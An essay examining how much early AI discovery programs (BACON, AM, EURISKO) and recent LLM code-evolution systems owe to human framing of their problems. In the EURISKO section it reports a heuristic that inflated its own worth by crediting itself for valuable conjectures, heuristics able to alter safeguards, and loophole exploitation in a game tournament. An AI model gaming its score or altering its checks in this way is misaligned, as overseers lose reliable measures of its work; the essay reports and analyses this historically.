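D and P both rise from planet A to planet C, so the first heuristic applies and the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the second heuristic applies and the program multiplies D/P by D, which gives D²/P. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms to get D³/P². The products for the three planets are 1 × 1, 2 × 0.5 and 3 × 0.333. All three equal 1, so the program applies the third heuristic and proposes that D³/P² is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

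None of BACON's three rules mentions planets, and the same rules lead from the times and distances of a falling object to Galileo's law that distance divided by the square of the time is constant. So the builders were right that the rules are general, and a critic who suspects that Kepler's law was hidden in the program has to look for it in the rest of the set-up.

### What the builders supplied

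| Choice | What people gave BACON for Kepler's third law |
|---|---|
| Question | Does some combination of these quantities stay constant? |
| Representation | Two columns, both of which appear in the law |
| Moves | Multiplying and dividing columns |
| Score | A column is constant if every value lies within a set percentage of the average |
| Data | Three invented planets that obey the law exactly |
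| Reported outputs | A small number of chosen cases, mostly successes |

The two columns gave the program the most help, because they left out everything else that someone might record about the planets. People also had to choose how to measure distance. They measured it from the sun, which makes sense only to someone who already accepts that planets go round the sun, and they used an average, because a planet's distance changes during its orbit. Once D and P are the only columns, very little searching remains. In Miller and Banerjee's version, the smallest search that can reach Kepler's law contains ten combinations of the two.

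If the builders had provided ten columns instead of two, the program would have had 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs to compare at the first step instead of one. If every pair produced a new column, it would then have had 55 columns and 1,440 new pairs to compare at the second step, compared with two new pairs in the original version.

A computer can make 1,440 comparisons almost instantly, so accidental patterns are a bigger problem than the extra time. If the values in an irrelevant column are in random order, with no ties, they have a one in three chance of rising or falling steadily across three planets, since two of the six possible orders do so. Eight irrelevant columns would therefore produce two or three false trends with distance on average, and the program would follow them up just as it does the real one. With the six planets Kepler knew, the chance for each column drops to one in 360. Three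 planets are enough for the demonstration only because someone had already removed the irrelevant columns.

The perfect data matter less. Schaffer (1993), in *Bivariate Scientific Function Finding in a Sampled, Real-Data Testbed*, worked through BACON's steps with modern measurements of five real planets. The values of D³/P² all fell within about 0.1 per cent of their average, so the program would have found the law with a very strict definition of "constant", but not with a careless one. On the three invented planets, a tolerance of 55 per cent would make the program stop one step early and report D²/P as constant, because 1, 2 and 3 all lie within 55 per cent of 2.

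The moves also favoured Kepler's law. Albrecht Heeffer, a historian and philosopher of science, points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that another formula fits the three planets perfectly:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

Heeffer argues that BACON didn't find this formula because its builders had set up its rules to find Kepler's. The example is weak evidence, because some formula of this type passes through any three points with different distances. A fourth planet at distance 16 would distinguish the two formulas, since Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and the rival formula gives 69. But Heeffer is right that the program's rules determined the result. A later version, BACON.5, has a rule for finding polynomials, which are sums of powers like the formula above. It repeatedly computes how fast one column changes relative to another until the result is constant. Three planets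 yield only one second-stage value, so BACON.5 would have chosen Heeffer's formula from the same table, unless the rule required more than one value before treating the result as constant.

### What later versions added

The builders improved the program in ways that answer some of these criticisms. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) describes a version that could handle several variables, organise its findings in levels and discover that some variables were irrelevant.

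The levels are easiest to see with a gas. Miller and Banerjee use 27 measurements of volume, covering three pressures, three temperatures and three amounts of gas. The program first keeps temperature and amount fixed and changes only the pressure. At 10 degrees, with one unit of gas, pressures of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 go with volumes of about 0.28, 0.14 and 0.09, so pressure times volume is roughly constant. The program repeats this for each temperature and amount, then treats the constants it has found as a new column of data. They rise in a straight line with temperature. At the third level, the slope of that line equals the amount of gas, and the height at which it starts equals 273 times the amount. Putting the levels together gives the ideal gas law:

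volume = amount × (temperature + 273) ÷ pressure

BACON worked out from the data, without being given it, the number 273, which corresponds to absolute zero at about −273 °C. In this demonstration, however, the data had been generated from the ideal gas law.

The same method deals with irrelevant variables. If the program changes one quantity, holds the others fixed, and the volume stays the same, that quantity doesn't matter. But this only works if someone can run the experiment. An astronomer cannot move Mars outwards while keeping its brightness fixed, so the method would not have helped with ten columns of facts about planets. Langley and Zytkow add that one version of BACON changed its experiments after finding an irrelevant variable, but this ability was lost later when the builders turned to other issues. Its successor FAHRENHEIT could mark such variables and skip them.

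Working in levels also meant that people had to choose the order in which to vary the quantities. Langley and Zytkow show why this matters with Black's law, which gives the final temperature of a mixture of two substances. If one unit of water at 20 degrees is mixed with M units at 40 degrees, the final temperature is 20(1 + 2M)/(1 + M), a formula that BACON's heuristics cannot find. If the temperatures vary first, however, each step produces a straight line and the program reaches the full law. The temperatures came first in every published run on Black's law. Zytkow's FAHRENHEIT removes some of the dependence on order by setting aside a variable it can't handle and trying the next one.

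The most impressive addition was the ability to postulate intrinsic properties, which are hidden quantities attached to particular objects. Langley and colleagues give an example based on Ohm's work on electric currents. The program receives the names of three batteries and three wires, and the current for each pairing of battery and wire, but no measurements of the batteries or wires.

| | Wire X | Wire Y | Wire Z | Current compared with battery A |
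|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 3.476 | 4.876 | 3.059 | 1 |
| Battery B | 3.978 | 5.580 | 3.501 | 1.144 |
| Battery C | 5.563 | 7.803 | 4.895 | 1.600 |

Because BACON cannot multiply or divide names, it gives each wire a number equal to the current the wire carries with battery A. At this stage the number has no explanatory value, because it is just the current under another name. The program then tries battery B and finds that every current is 1.144 times the wire's number. With battery C, every current is 1.6 times that number. The ratio didn't have to be the same for every wire, so the number now describes something real about the wire, which physicists call its conductance. The program then gives each battery a number too, which corresponds to its voltage.

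Here BACON itself has added a column to the table, so it has some framing autonomy over the representation. This resembles giving each square of a chessboard a colour. Alai accepts this as only the most elementary step towards a theory, because the program identifies the new property only by its effect and has no account of what conductance is or what else it might explain. That seems fair, though much good science has also begun with a number that nobody could yet explain.

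In other cases, people had already done part of the work in preparing the inputs. BACON.5 found the whole-number pattern that the chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro pointed out in 1860. For three compounds of hydrogen, its table had the values 0.0892, 0.1338 and 0.0892, which are 2, 3 and 2 times 0.0446. The program found that common divisor by itself, but people had chosen the quantities and divided the weight of hydrogen by the volume of the compound to get each value. People also had to interpret the result because, as Alai points out, the program found only numbers, and a reader needs to know some atomic chemistry to recognise them as atomic weights.

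### The argument over ready-made representations

In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made BACON one of their main examples of a general fault in AI. They argued that much of human thinking consists of turning a confusing situation into a usable representation, and that programs like BACON skip this step because people write the representation by hand. Kepler had many kinds of data, which he could interpret in many ways. They thought only hindsight could provide a neat table of distances and periods.

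Chalmers and colleagues reject the defence that BACON models one stage of discovery and another program could handle the earlier stage. They hold that nobody can separate perception from the rest of thinking, even in principle, so no "representation module" could prepare the table for BACON. This is because the way a person sees a situation depends on what they are trying to do with it, and changes as they make progress.

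*Analogy Just Looks like High Level Perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) answers the same criticism of programs that find analogies. Such a program might start from descriptions of an atom and the solar system and match their parts. The paper defends studying this matching as a separate process that works the same way whatever the subject. On this view, building the descriptions is a different process, and researchers can learn about one without having solved the other.

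Their reply concerns analogy, but the same defence works for BACON up to a point. A program that is good at finding laws in tables has achieved something, even if people made the tables. This does not justify saying that the program did what Kepler did. Whether making the table can be separated from searching it probably varies from case to case. One program could make the table and another could search it if the astronomer can list the relevant quantities before looking for a law. But if the astronomer has to try a law, see it fail and then measure something else, the programs would need to keep passing the work back and forth.

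### Kepler's data and BACON's

Heeffer compared BACON's inputs with the data the historical discoverers had. BACON's builders had claimed that the data were essentially the same for Kepler's third law and the sine law of refraction.

The distances BACON.3 used to find Kepler's third law are close to Kepler's own. Taking the Earth's distance as 1, BACON.3 used 5.199 for Jupiter, and Kepler had 5.200 in 1618. Heeffer objects to the other column of data. BACON.3 worked out how quickly each planet's angle changes as seen from the sun, rather than being given the periods, and Heeffer finds no table of these rates in the book where Kepler published the law.

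This objection is weak because anyone who knows the planets' periods can calculate the rates. They are 360 degrees divided by the number of days in each planet's year, which gives 0.986 for the Earth and 0.524 for Mars. (Heeffer also labels the constant column D³s, where s is the rate, and blames the program's tolerance for the Earth's mismatched figure. The figures do match D³s², which is Kepler's law written with rates.) A better objection is that astronomers observe from the Earth and cannot measure an angle from the sun, so someone had to convert the observations before the program could begin.

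The sine law is a much worse case for BACON. Light bends when it passes from one material into another, such as from air into water. Under the law, the sine of the angle at which it arrives and the sine of the angle at which it continues always have the same ratio for a given pair of materials. BACON.4 had no rule for computing a sine from an angle, so its table already contained the sines, and its builders wrote that they "simply told the system to examine the sines". BACON.5 was instead given the lengths of two sides of a right-angled triangle, but dividing one by the other gives the sine. In the table as Heeffer reproduces it, three of the nine rows cannot be measurements, because they contain a sine greater than 1, which no real angle has.

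Heeffer then asks what BACON would have done with the real historical data. The standard figures came from Ptolemy in the second century. For light entering water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, he listed refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. The increases are 7.5, 7 and 6.5, and each increase throughout the table is half a degree smaller than the one before. BACON.5's rule for polynomials looks for this kind of regularity, so it would have produced a formula that fits Ptolemy's table perfectly but differs from the sine law.

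Heeffer thinks the regularity came from an old custom of building tables with steadily shrinking increases. Kepler, who worked from Witelo's medieval version of the table, also noticed the pattern and concluded that Witelo had adjusted his measurements to make them orderly. BACON.5 would have reported the same pattern as a law. Kepler's distrust of the table required some idea of how people make tables, which BACON had no way to represent.

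Kepler then drew a diagram of the light's path and tested about eleven relations between its lines. He rejected them all, although the right ratio was available in the same diagram. Heeffer sees this method as different from BACON's because Kepler started with a geometrical idea and checked it against the data. The evidence for this is good in the case of refraction, where Kepler wrote down his failures, but thin for the third law. Kepler recorded that the idea for the law came to him on 8 March 1618, that he rejected it after a calculation, and that he returned to it on 15 May, but he did not explain where it came from. Heeffer admits this but still concludes that induction from data does not fit the discovery at all, which goes further than the record allows.

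Langley and Zytkow had already conceded in 1988 that their programs do poorly as detailed models of what scientists did. They defended the programs as showing that a set of simple processes is enough to reach the same laws. Heeffer's comparison weakens that claim too, at least for the sine law, because the processes were enough only with data that the discoverers did not have.

### Fourteen students and Kepler's numbers

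Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, tried the framed task on people. They gave 14 subjects the distances and periods of the planets, without saying where the numbers came from or what the columns meant, and asked for a law to summarise the data. They recorded the subjects on tape as they worked.

Four of the 14 participants found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. The recordings showed that they mainly searched among possible formulas, trying one, checking its fit and then trying another. Their heuristics were similar to BACON's. Qin and Simon concluded that a person able to do well at a good university can rediscover the law under conditions rather like Kepler's, and that this requires no special creative process.

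This supports BACON as a model of how people find a formula for two columns of numbers. Hiding the labels was a good precaution because it prevented anyone from remembering the law. The agreement between the recordings and BACON's rules is better evidence than the fact that people and BACON reached the same answer.

But the students worked in very different conditions from Kepler's. They knew that there was a law to find and that it involved only these two columns. They had also grown up with algebra and with the idea that a law of nature is a formula, which was far from routine in 1618. Kepler had worked on Brahe's observations for 17 years before he found the relation. If four of the 14 students could find it in a laboratory session, he must have spent most of those years on things other than fitting a formula to D and P, some of them unrelated to the law. The experiment therefore supports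 Chalmers and colleagues at least as much as it supports Simon.

Most of the subjects failed at the framed task, and nine did not come close to the answer, so the task was not trivial. Still, some succeeded without knowing any astronomy. Comparing these subjects with a second group who had to pick the two useful columns out of ten would better show how much the framing helped.

### What inspecting a program can and cannot show

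Reading a program's rules, without running it, can settle some questions that are very hard to answer about a modern language model. BACON's heuristics contain no stored copy of Kepler's law, so the program cannot have retrieved it. They also contain no way to turn an angle into a sine, so if a run ends in the sine law, that conversion must have come from outside the heuristics.

Readers cannot tell from the rules how many other set-ups the builders tried, or how they picked the examples they published. Schaffer (1990), in *A Proven Domain-Independent Scientific Function-Finding Algorithm*, found only six sets of real scientific data in five reports on BACON and its successors. When the builders ran BACON on real data, they chose a different tolerance for each of three cases, each just loose enough for the program to find the scientist's law. Miller and Banerjee similarly count a success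 if any one combination of settings works. Such a success shows that the program can find the law, but a scientist with a new problem would not know which settings to use.

To test BACON on problems that nobody had picked to suit it, Schaffer rebuilt its basic method and fixed the settings in advance. He then collected 100 new cases from early volumes of the journal *Physical Review* in which a physicist had proposed a formula relating two measured quantities. With a tolerance of 30 per cent, the program proposed the physicist's formula in 33 cases, a different and presumably wrong one in about 31, and nothing in the rest. Tightening the tolerance to 7.5 per cent reduced the matches to about 18 and the presumed errors to about 14. This is a respectable result for a program with no knowledge of physics, but a user would have no way of telling which of its formulas were right.

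Schaffer also found that BACON's search, the part its builders had written most about, was not responsible for most of its successes. He replaced the search with a list of six simple combinations, such as y/x and xy, and had the program report whichever was most nearly constant, provided it stayed within 10 per cent. On 75 of the new cases, this version matched the physicist 13 times. A version that kept the search but could report only simple formulas matched about ten times at the same tolerance. Most of the successes came from the test for constancy, a part for which the builders had said they "hold no particular brief". Nobody could have learned this from the rules alone, because they do not show how often each one affects the result.

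Kepler's law is an exception because D³/P² is not among the six combinations, so BACON has to search to find it. Such formulas were uncommon in the journal, where four simple types accounted for 70 of the 100 cases. In all 100, a physicist had already decided which two quantities to put in the table.

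## Inspection of early programs: AM and EURISKO

*AM* (Lenat, 1976), a doctoral thesis at Stanford, described the program AM, which started with some elementary ideas about sets and looked for interesting mathematics. BACON always received a table of numbers and a question about it, but AM received neither. It had no theorem to prove and no test for being finished, so a run ended when the computer ran out of memory. In its better runs it reached prime numbers and two famous statements about them. Of the early discovery programs, AM has the best claim to having chosen its own questions. Its successor, EURISKO, could also change its rules for choosing them.

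### How AM decided what to work on

AM began with 115 concepts, such as set, list, equality and union. Each concept had about 25 slots for properties such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth, and most slots started blank. AM worked only by filling in slots or checking their contents, which sometimes led it to create a new concept with its own blank slots.

At any moment there were about 4,000 blanks to fill, but a typical run completed only about 200 tasks, so AM's choice of tasks mattered a great deal. It kept a list of proposed tasks, called the agenda, and took the one with the highest priority. About 250 heuristics put tasks on the list. One was to try generalising any concept that had very few examples, because a slightly looser concept might be more interesting.

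A heuristic that proposed a task had to give a reason and rate it from 0 to 1,000. AM combined the ratings, R, with numbers for the worth of the action (A), the slot (F) and the concept (C):

priority = √(sum of R²) ÷ 1,000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

The formula's first factor could not exceed 1. Lenat calculates the priority of one task, checking the examples of primes, which has four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The first factor comes to 0.648. Checking is worth 100, examples are worth 700 and primes are worth 800, which makes the second factor 630. The product, 408, is the task's priority, and it would give the task about 41 seconds of computing time.

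AM calculated "interestingness" from numbers that came largely from its builder, Lenat. He set the worth of every action, slot and starting concept, and wrote the small formula each heuristic used to rate its reasons. AM could raise or lower a concept's worth as it learned more about the concept, but it could not write new rating formulas.

The exact scores mattered little. When Lenat gave all 115 starting concepts the same worth, AM made mostly the same major discoveries in the same order, but took about three times as long. It also took about three times as long when it chose at random from the top 20 tasks, and at least a hundred times as long when it chose at random from the whole agenda, with equal starting values and no task ever dropped. AM therefore needed a way to pick sensible tasks, but nobody had to tune the scores to lead it to primes. If people built the results in, they did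 so through the heuristics or the starting concepts.

### From sets to primes

AM's route to numbers began when it looked for examples of equality by testing random pairs of objects and found hardly any. In one such test on lists, two of 244 pairs matched. The heuristic about rare examples then led AM to generalise equality, and one of the results was a relation that holds between any two collections of the same size.

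AM next used CANONIZE, one of the operations it started with. CANONIZE takes a strict relation and a looser one, and looks for a standard form that turns the looser relation into the strict one. Here it replaced every member of a collection with the same mark, T. The collections (a b c) and (x y z) both became (T T T), so collections of the same size became equal. AM made a new concept out of these bags of marks (a bag is an unordered collection in which repeats count). The user renamed the concept "Numbers".

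AM was now close to arithmetic. Combining (T T) and (T T T) gives five marks, which is addition. Replacing each mark in (T T) with a copy of (T T T), then removing the inner brackets, gives six marks, which is multiplication. One heuristic was to look at the inverse of any interesting operation, and the inverse of multiplication gives all the ways of factoring a number. Another was to look at extreme cases, so AM looked at numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, which are the primes.

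| Tasks in the best run | What AM did | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| 41–44 | Loosened equality to "same size" and reduced collections to rows of T's | Named the rows "Numbers" |
| 45–57 | Built addition, subtraction and multiplication | Named the operations |
| 90 | Inverted multiplication to get factorisations | Supplied a new algorithm at task 142 |
| 144 | Pooled the factors to get divisors | Supplied a new algorithm at task 146 |
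| 149–152 | Grouped numbers by how many divisors they have | Named the group with two "Primes" |
| 177–181 | Found only one prime factorisation for each number | Named this "unique factorization" |
| 194–198 | Found that even numbers seem to be sums of two primes | Named this "Goldbach's conjecture" |

AM had no concept of proof, so unique factorisation and Goldbach's conjecture were, for AM, conjectures that fitted its examples. It predicted that unique factorisation would be useful and that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless". Both predictions came from a single rule, though they resemble a mathematician's taste. Under this rule, a conjecture was likely to be useful if it linked a concept to the operation the concept came from. AM had found primes by looking at divisors, and unique factorisation links primes to multiplication and division, while Goldbach's conjecture links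 them to addition.

Lenat describes deriving the heuristics from known discoveries. He took a discovery, worked backwards to simpler ideas and wrote down a general rule for each step. The example in the thesis is prime numbers, which lead back to divisors and then to multiplication. When AM reached primes, it was following a path that Lenat had already traced in reverse.

Lenat's reasonable defence was that each rule had to be useful in many situations. The rule about extreme cases also led AM to numbers with unusually many divisors, and Lenat then did some new mathematics on them. When he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there with its existing heuristics. This is good evidence that the rules were more than a disguised way of producing primes.

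### Gaps in the record

The user could interrupt AM at any time and choose another task from the top of the agenda. Lenat found that steering it this way roughly doubled its speed and led to a few discoveries it would otherwise have missed. He writes that AM received "no help from the user" in the run summarised above, but the task list for that run records the user supplying algorithms for square roots, factorisations and divisors.

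AM already had slow methods of its own for all three, so this help may only have saved time. The case of divisors is more puzzling, because the thesis defines factorisations using only numbers above 1. The factorisations of 12 are therefore (12), (2 6), (2 2 3) and (3 4), and pooling them gives 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, but not 1. By this definition a prime such as 13 has one divisor, itself, but AM counted two. The summary of the run does not show where the 1 came from. The user supplied an algorithm for divisors three tasks before AM grouped numbers by how many divisors they had, so the algorithm may have changed the concept as well as speeding it up. AM could have separated out the primes either way, but their origin is unclear from the record.

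Claims about how much AM discovered also vary. Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, says that AM rediscovered "hundreds of common concepts" in an hour. Lenat's thesis describes a run of about an hour in which AM went from 115 concepts to about 300. Of the 185 or so new concepts, Lenat counted 25 as winners, 100 as acceptable and 60 as losers. The run he chose to summarise was perhaps the best of many, and he left out some of the duller tasks.

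In their case study of AM, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complain that much AI research consists of building impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They find AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance, and argue that other researchers cannot build on work of this kind. Their criticism also applies to claims about AM's autonomy, because readers need an exact description of the program to tell whether it reached the concept of number through a general rule or through an operation that does little except produce that concept.

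This matters most for CANONIZE, since all of AM's arithmetic depended on it. Haase (1987) rebuilt parts of AM and reports in *Discovery Systems* that AM used CANONIZE only once, to get from bags to numbers. CANONIZE could recognise only a few fixed ways of changing a list, such as reordering, adding or altering its members. One of these, ignoring what the members are, leads to numbers. Haase also points out that AM had only found an interesting kind of bag, and that the user connected it to numbers by naming it. The name gave AM no new abilities, but it probably affected how impressive the result looked to readers.

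Ritchie (1991) observes in *Learning from am* that very little later work built on AM's apparent breakthrough. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. That judgement is a little harsh on AM's builder, who spent years trying to explain why the program had stalled and came to think his first explanation was wrong.

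### Why Lisp suited mathematics

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and John Seely Brown, appeared immediately after Ritchie and Hanna's criticism in the same journal. Lenat and Brown accept that AM could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, and that getting a program to do so had been much harder than expected. They also ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such a program discovers. Lenat had credited AM's success to its heuristics in his thesis, but he and Brown now give a crucial role to the way AM represented its concepts.

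Lenat, in *EURISKO*, had set out the mechanism a year earlier. AM stored the definition of a concept as a short program in Lisp, the language in which AM itself was written. The program tested whether an object was an example of the concept. In slightly simplified Lisp, the test for a set of sets is:

```
(and (set? s) (every s set?))
```

This requires s to be a set and every member of s to be a set too. AM could make a new concept by putting "list" in place of "set":

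```
(and (list? s) (every s list?))
```

The result is a test for a list of lists. AM would treat it as a worthwhile concept, give it a form with blank slots and perhaps look for examples later. Changing only the first "set" instead gives a list of sets, and changing "every" to "some" gives a set with at least one set among its members. A program can make these changes without understanding sets, and most of them still produce something a mathematician could talk about.

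Lisp has close ties to mathematics. Its basic operations deal with functions, lists and logical conditions, so it can express many mathematical ideas in a line or two. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring small Lisp programs, and that its success looked "much more like a fluke" in that light. He gave part of the credit to John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and to the logician Alonzo Church.

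The explanation is convincing but incomplete, and it would be stronger if someone had run AM's heuristics on definitions written in a less suitable language. The heuristics also mattered. AM became a hundred times slower when it chose tasks at random, even with its definitions still in Lisp. The language made good concepts common enough to find, but without the heuristics AM would have spent most of its time on bad ones.

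AM declined for the same reason. As it combined concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page of code, and small changes to code that long seldom give anything useful. AM needed new heuristics suited to numbers, but it still had only the ones written for its original concepts. It never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, and its work in number theory stopped.

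### EURISKO and the rules for changing rules

EURISKO, which Lenat began in 1976, stored heuristics the same way as other concepts, so that heuristics could change one another. Lenat reports that the results were terrible at first. Each heuristic consisted mainly of an "if" part and a "then" part, both large blocks of Lisp, sometimes over a page long. This was a worse form of the problem that had stopped AM.

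The remedy was to split the blocks into small pieces with more specific jobs. One slot held a quick test of whether a heuristic might apply, another held the full test, and others specified what to print or which concepts to create. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to three, small changes again produced useful heuristics. EURISKO could also add slots. During circuit design, the "parts" slot became overloaded, and a heuristic split it into gates, wires and other kinds of part. This gave the program some framing autonomy over its representation and moves. It could transform its conceptual space, in Boden's sense, although people had supplied its starting vocabulary.

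Lenat describes how EURISKO learned from a bad change. The program took a heuristic whose quick test required several conditions at once and replaced "and" with "or". The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than the old one. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It gave each rule only a limited chance of being followed, recorded how the rules performed, and eventually kept two, one in altered form.

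Changing the rules could also corrupt the score. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, so they could have altered any safeguard as well. Lenat finally set aside a small section of code that the rest of the system could not modify. People had to control that part of the frame to keep the worth numbers meaningful.

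In circuit design, EURISKO began by arranging regions of semiconductor and electric fields, and it soon rediscovered several well-known devices. James Gibbons, the Stanford engineer advising on the project, decided that this level of description was too low, and the team switched to describing the paths along which current flows. EURISKO's heuristics about symmetry then produced a compact new device almost immediately, but Gibbons's choice of representation had made it easy to find.

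### The fleet game

EURISKO's most famous success came in a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets then fight. A ship has about 50 settings with roughly ten values each, which allows around 10^50 designs.

Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO changed the design, simulated a battle against the previous version and looked for rules that would explain why one side had won. To choose between two possible rules, it could build fleets that followed one and broke the other. The first changes were random, but the rules it found increasingly guided later changes.

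EURISKO's winning fleet in 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of EURISKO's ships and five of the enemy's. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast ships that had no armour.

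Some of EURISKO's ideas exploited quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledges that the program had found loopholes rather than principles of naval design. He thought its lack of common sense was an advantage here, because other players relied on designs that would have been sensible in a real war.

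The tournament's organisers had set the task and the measure of success, which was winning battles. EURISKO chose the ships and wrote many of the rules for improving them. It ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours, or roughly a hundred times in all, Lenat went through its heuristics, removing those he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the win "60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won without the other.

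Lenat had no experience of winning fleets to pass on to EURISKO. George Johnson, a journalist who interviewed him three years later, quotes him as saying that he never played the game by hand. Lenat also says EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. His own contribution was mainly to stop it from spending long periods on mistakes.

The 60/40 split is a candid impression, not a measurement. Each morning's deletions affected what EURISKO tried the next night, so the two contributions can't simply be added together. A better test would be to run the program again without the deletions and see how good a fleet it designed. This may now be possible. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame describes finding both programs and files for the Traveller game in a public archive in November 2023, after Lenat's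 death. Another user has since run EURISKO with almost no changes.

### Concepts a program can use again

Lenat's explanation concerns the length of definitions. Haase adds that a program must also be able to build further concepts from its new ones, a requirement he calls closure. If AM could only combine its original 115 concepts two at a time, each way of combining them would give at most 115 × 115 = 13,225 results. To go further, AM has to use those results as inputs.

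Many of AM's heuristics could be applied again to their own results. For example, if some members of one group also belonged to another, AM could create a concept for the overlap and then look for overlaps with that concept. CANONIZE could not be reused this way, because it represented the size three by a single object, (T T T), which had no internal differences left for it to work on. In Haase's view, CANONIZE was useless after its first success.

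CYRANO, the program Haase built to follow AM and EURISKO, treats "three" as the class of all collections with three members. The class is a concept like any other, so the program can in principle group such classes again. For example, it could put together all the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 3, which would lead to one of the ideas AM never mastered. CYRANO also carries operations over to the new level, so that joining two lists becomes adding two sizes. This approach explains well why CANONIZE worked only once, but it was still largely untested as a method of discovery, because in 1987 CYRANO had not progressed far enough to show how a program should choose among all the classes it could form.

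Both explanations attribute much of AM's success to whoever designed its language. Lenat, who built AM, later reached a similar judgement. He wrote that "little significance can be attached" to its discovery of arithmetic, because it already had bags, which are the natural way to represent numbers that someone wants to add or multiply. Sets would not have worked, since a set ignores repeats and (T T T) would have collapsed to a single T. Nobody asked AM to find arithmetic, and none of its heuristics referred to primes. But its starting language allowed repeats, could reduce a collection to its size, and made the next few ideas short enough to reach by small changes. People can therefore fix much of the frame by choosing the language, even if they never pose a question, and the same is possible in present-day systems that evolve computer code.

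## Controlled experiments that change the problem set-up

Nobody ran AM on definitions written in a less convenient language than Lisp, so Lenat's explanation of its success remained untested. Researchers have since run experiments of this kind on newer systems. They keep the searcher (the language model and the procedure that drives it) the same and change one part of the frame, such as the representation or the score. Then they keep the frame and change the searcher. If a new frame improves the result far more than a new searcher does, the old frame probably limited the result. Schaffer had already replaced BACON's search with six fixed combinations, which did at least as well.

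### How language models evolve code

Most of the recent experiments use code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system of the same kind.

One test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A person writes an evaluator, a short program that checks an arrangement and adds up the radii. The language model writes a program that produces an arrangement, and the evaluator scores it. The system then puts some of the earlier programs into a new prompt, asks the model for a better one, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. AlphaEvolve reached a total of 2.63586, against a previous record of 2.634.

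People supply the question, the score and the form an answer must take. The model chooses how to write the program, which can list the coordinates directly or search for them.

### Two simple baselines

AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve have elaborate rules for choosing which earlier programs to show the model. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether such rules help by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods, neither of which deliberately builds on the better programs. Repeated sampling sends the model the same prompt 2,000 times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without crashing, shows them to the model with their scores, and asks for 20 more. It starts over after ten rounds.

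The researchers compared ShinkaEvolve, repeated sampling and sequential sampling on nine problems from AlphaEvolve's original list, giving each method $20 of model calls per problem. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with very little expert advice. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six.

Each count includes two exact ties and one win that means little. In the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, both baselines placed 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve placed 402, but mathematicians already knew how to place 592. So the simple methods were about as good as ShinkaEvolve, not clearly better. The comparison looks fair to ShinkaEvolve, since Risi works at Sakana AI and the team adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings to improve its results.

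The wording of the prompt made a visible difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem gives the best known total, suggests putting larger circles near the centre and recommends particular optimisation software. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that did little more than describe the task. Six runs are very few, however. If the prompts were equally good and four of the six runs happened to succeed, all three runs with the standard prompt would be among the successes one time in five.

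The same hints made both baselines worse. Repeated sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the prompt after watching ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. If so, it would warn against errors that the other methods seldom make.

Another experiment used an unreliable score. The methods had to design scaffolds that would help a small language model answer competition mathematics questions. Each scaffold was scored on only about a hundred answers, so the ones that ranked highest were often just lucky. The winners' accuracy dropped by more than ten points on new questions (which were probably somewhat harder), and they did worse than asking the model several times and taking its most common answer. When the researchers re-tested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing one, repeated sampling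 found a scaffold that still did well on the new questions.

### Changing the formulation of one problem

Gideoni and colleagues also reformulated one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality. It concerns functions f that are symmetric about zero and their Fourier transforms f̂, which describe the same functions as mixtures of waves. A(f) is the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. If neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero, the product A(f) × A(f̂) cannot fall below some constant C. Nobody knows C exactly, but every suitable function gives an upper limit for it, so the task is to find a function with a small product.

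No computer can try every function, so a person first chooses a family to search:

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) × e^(−πx²)

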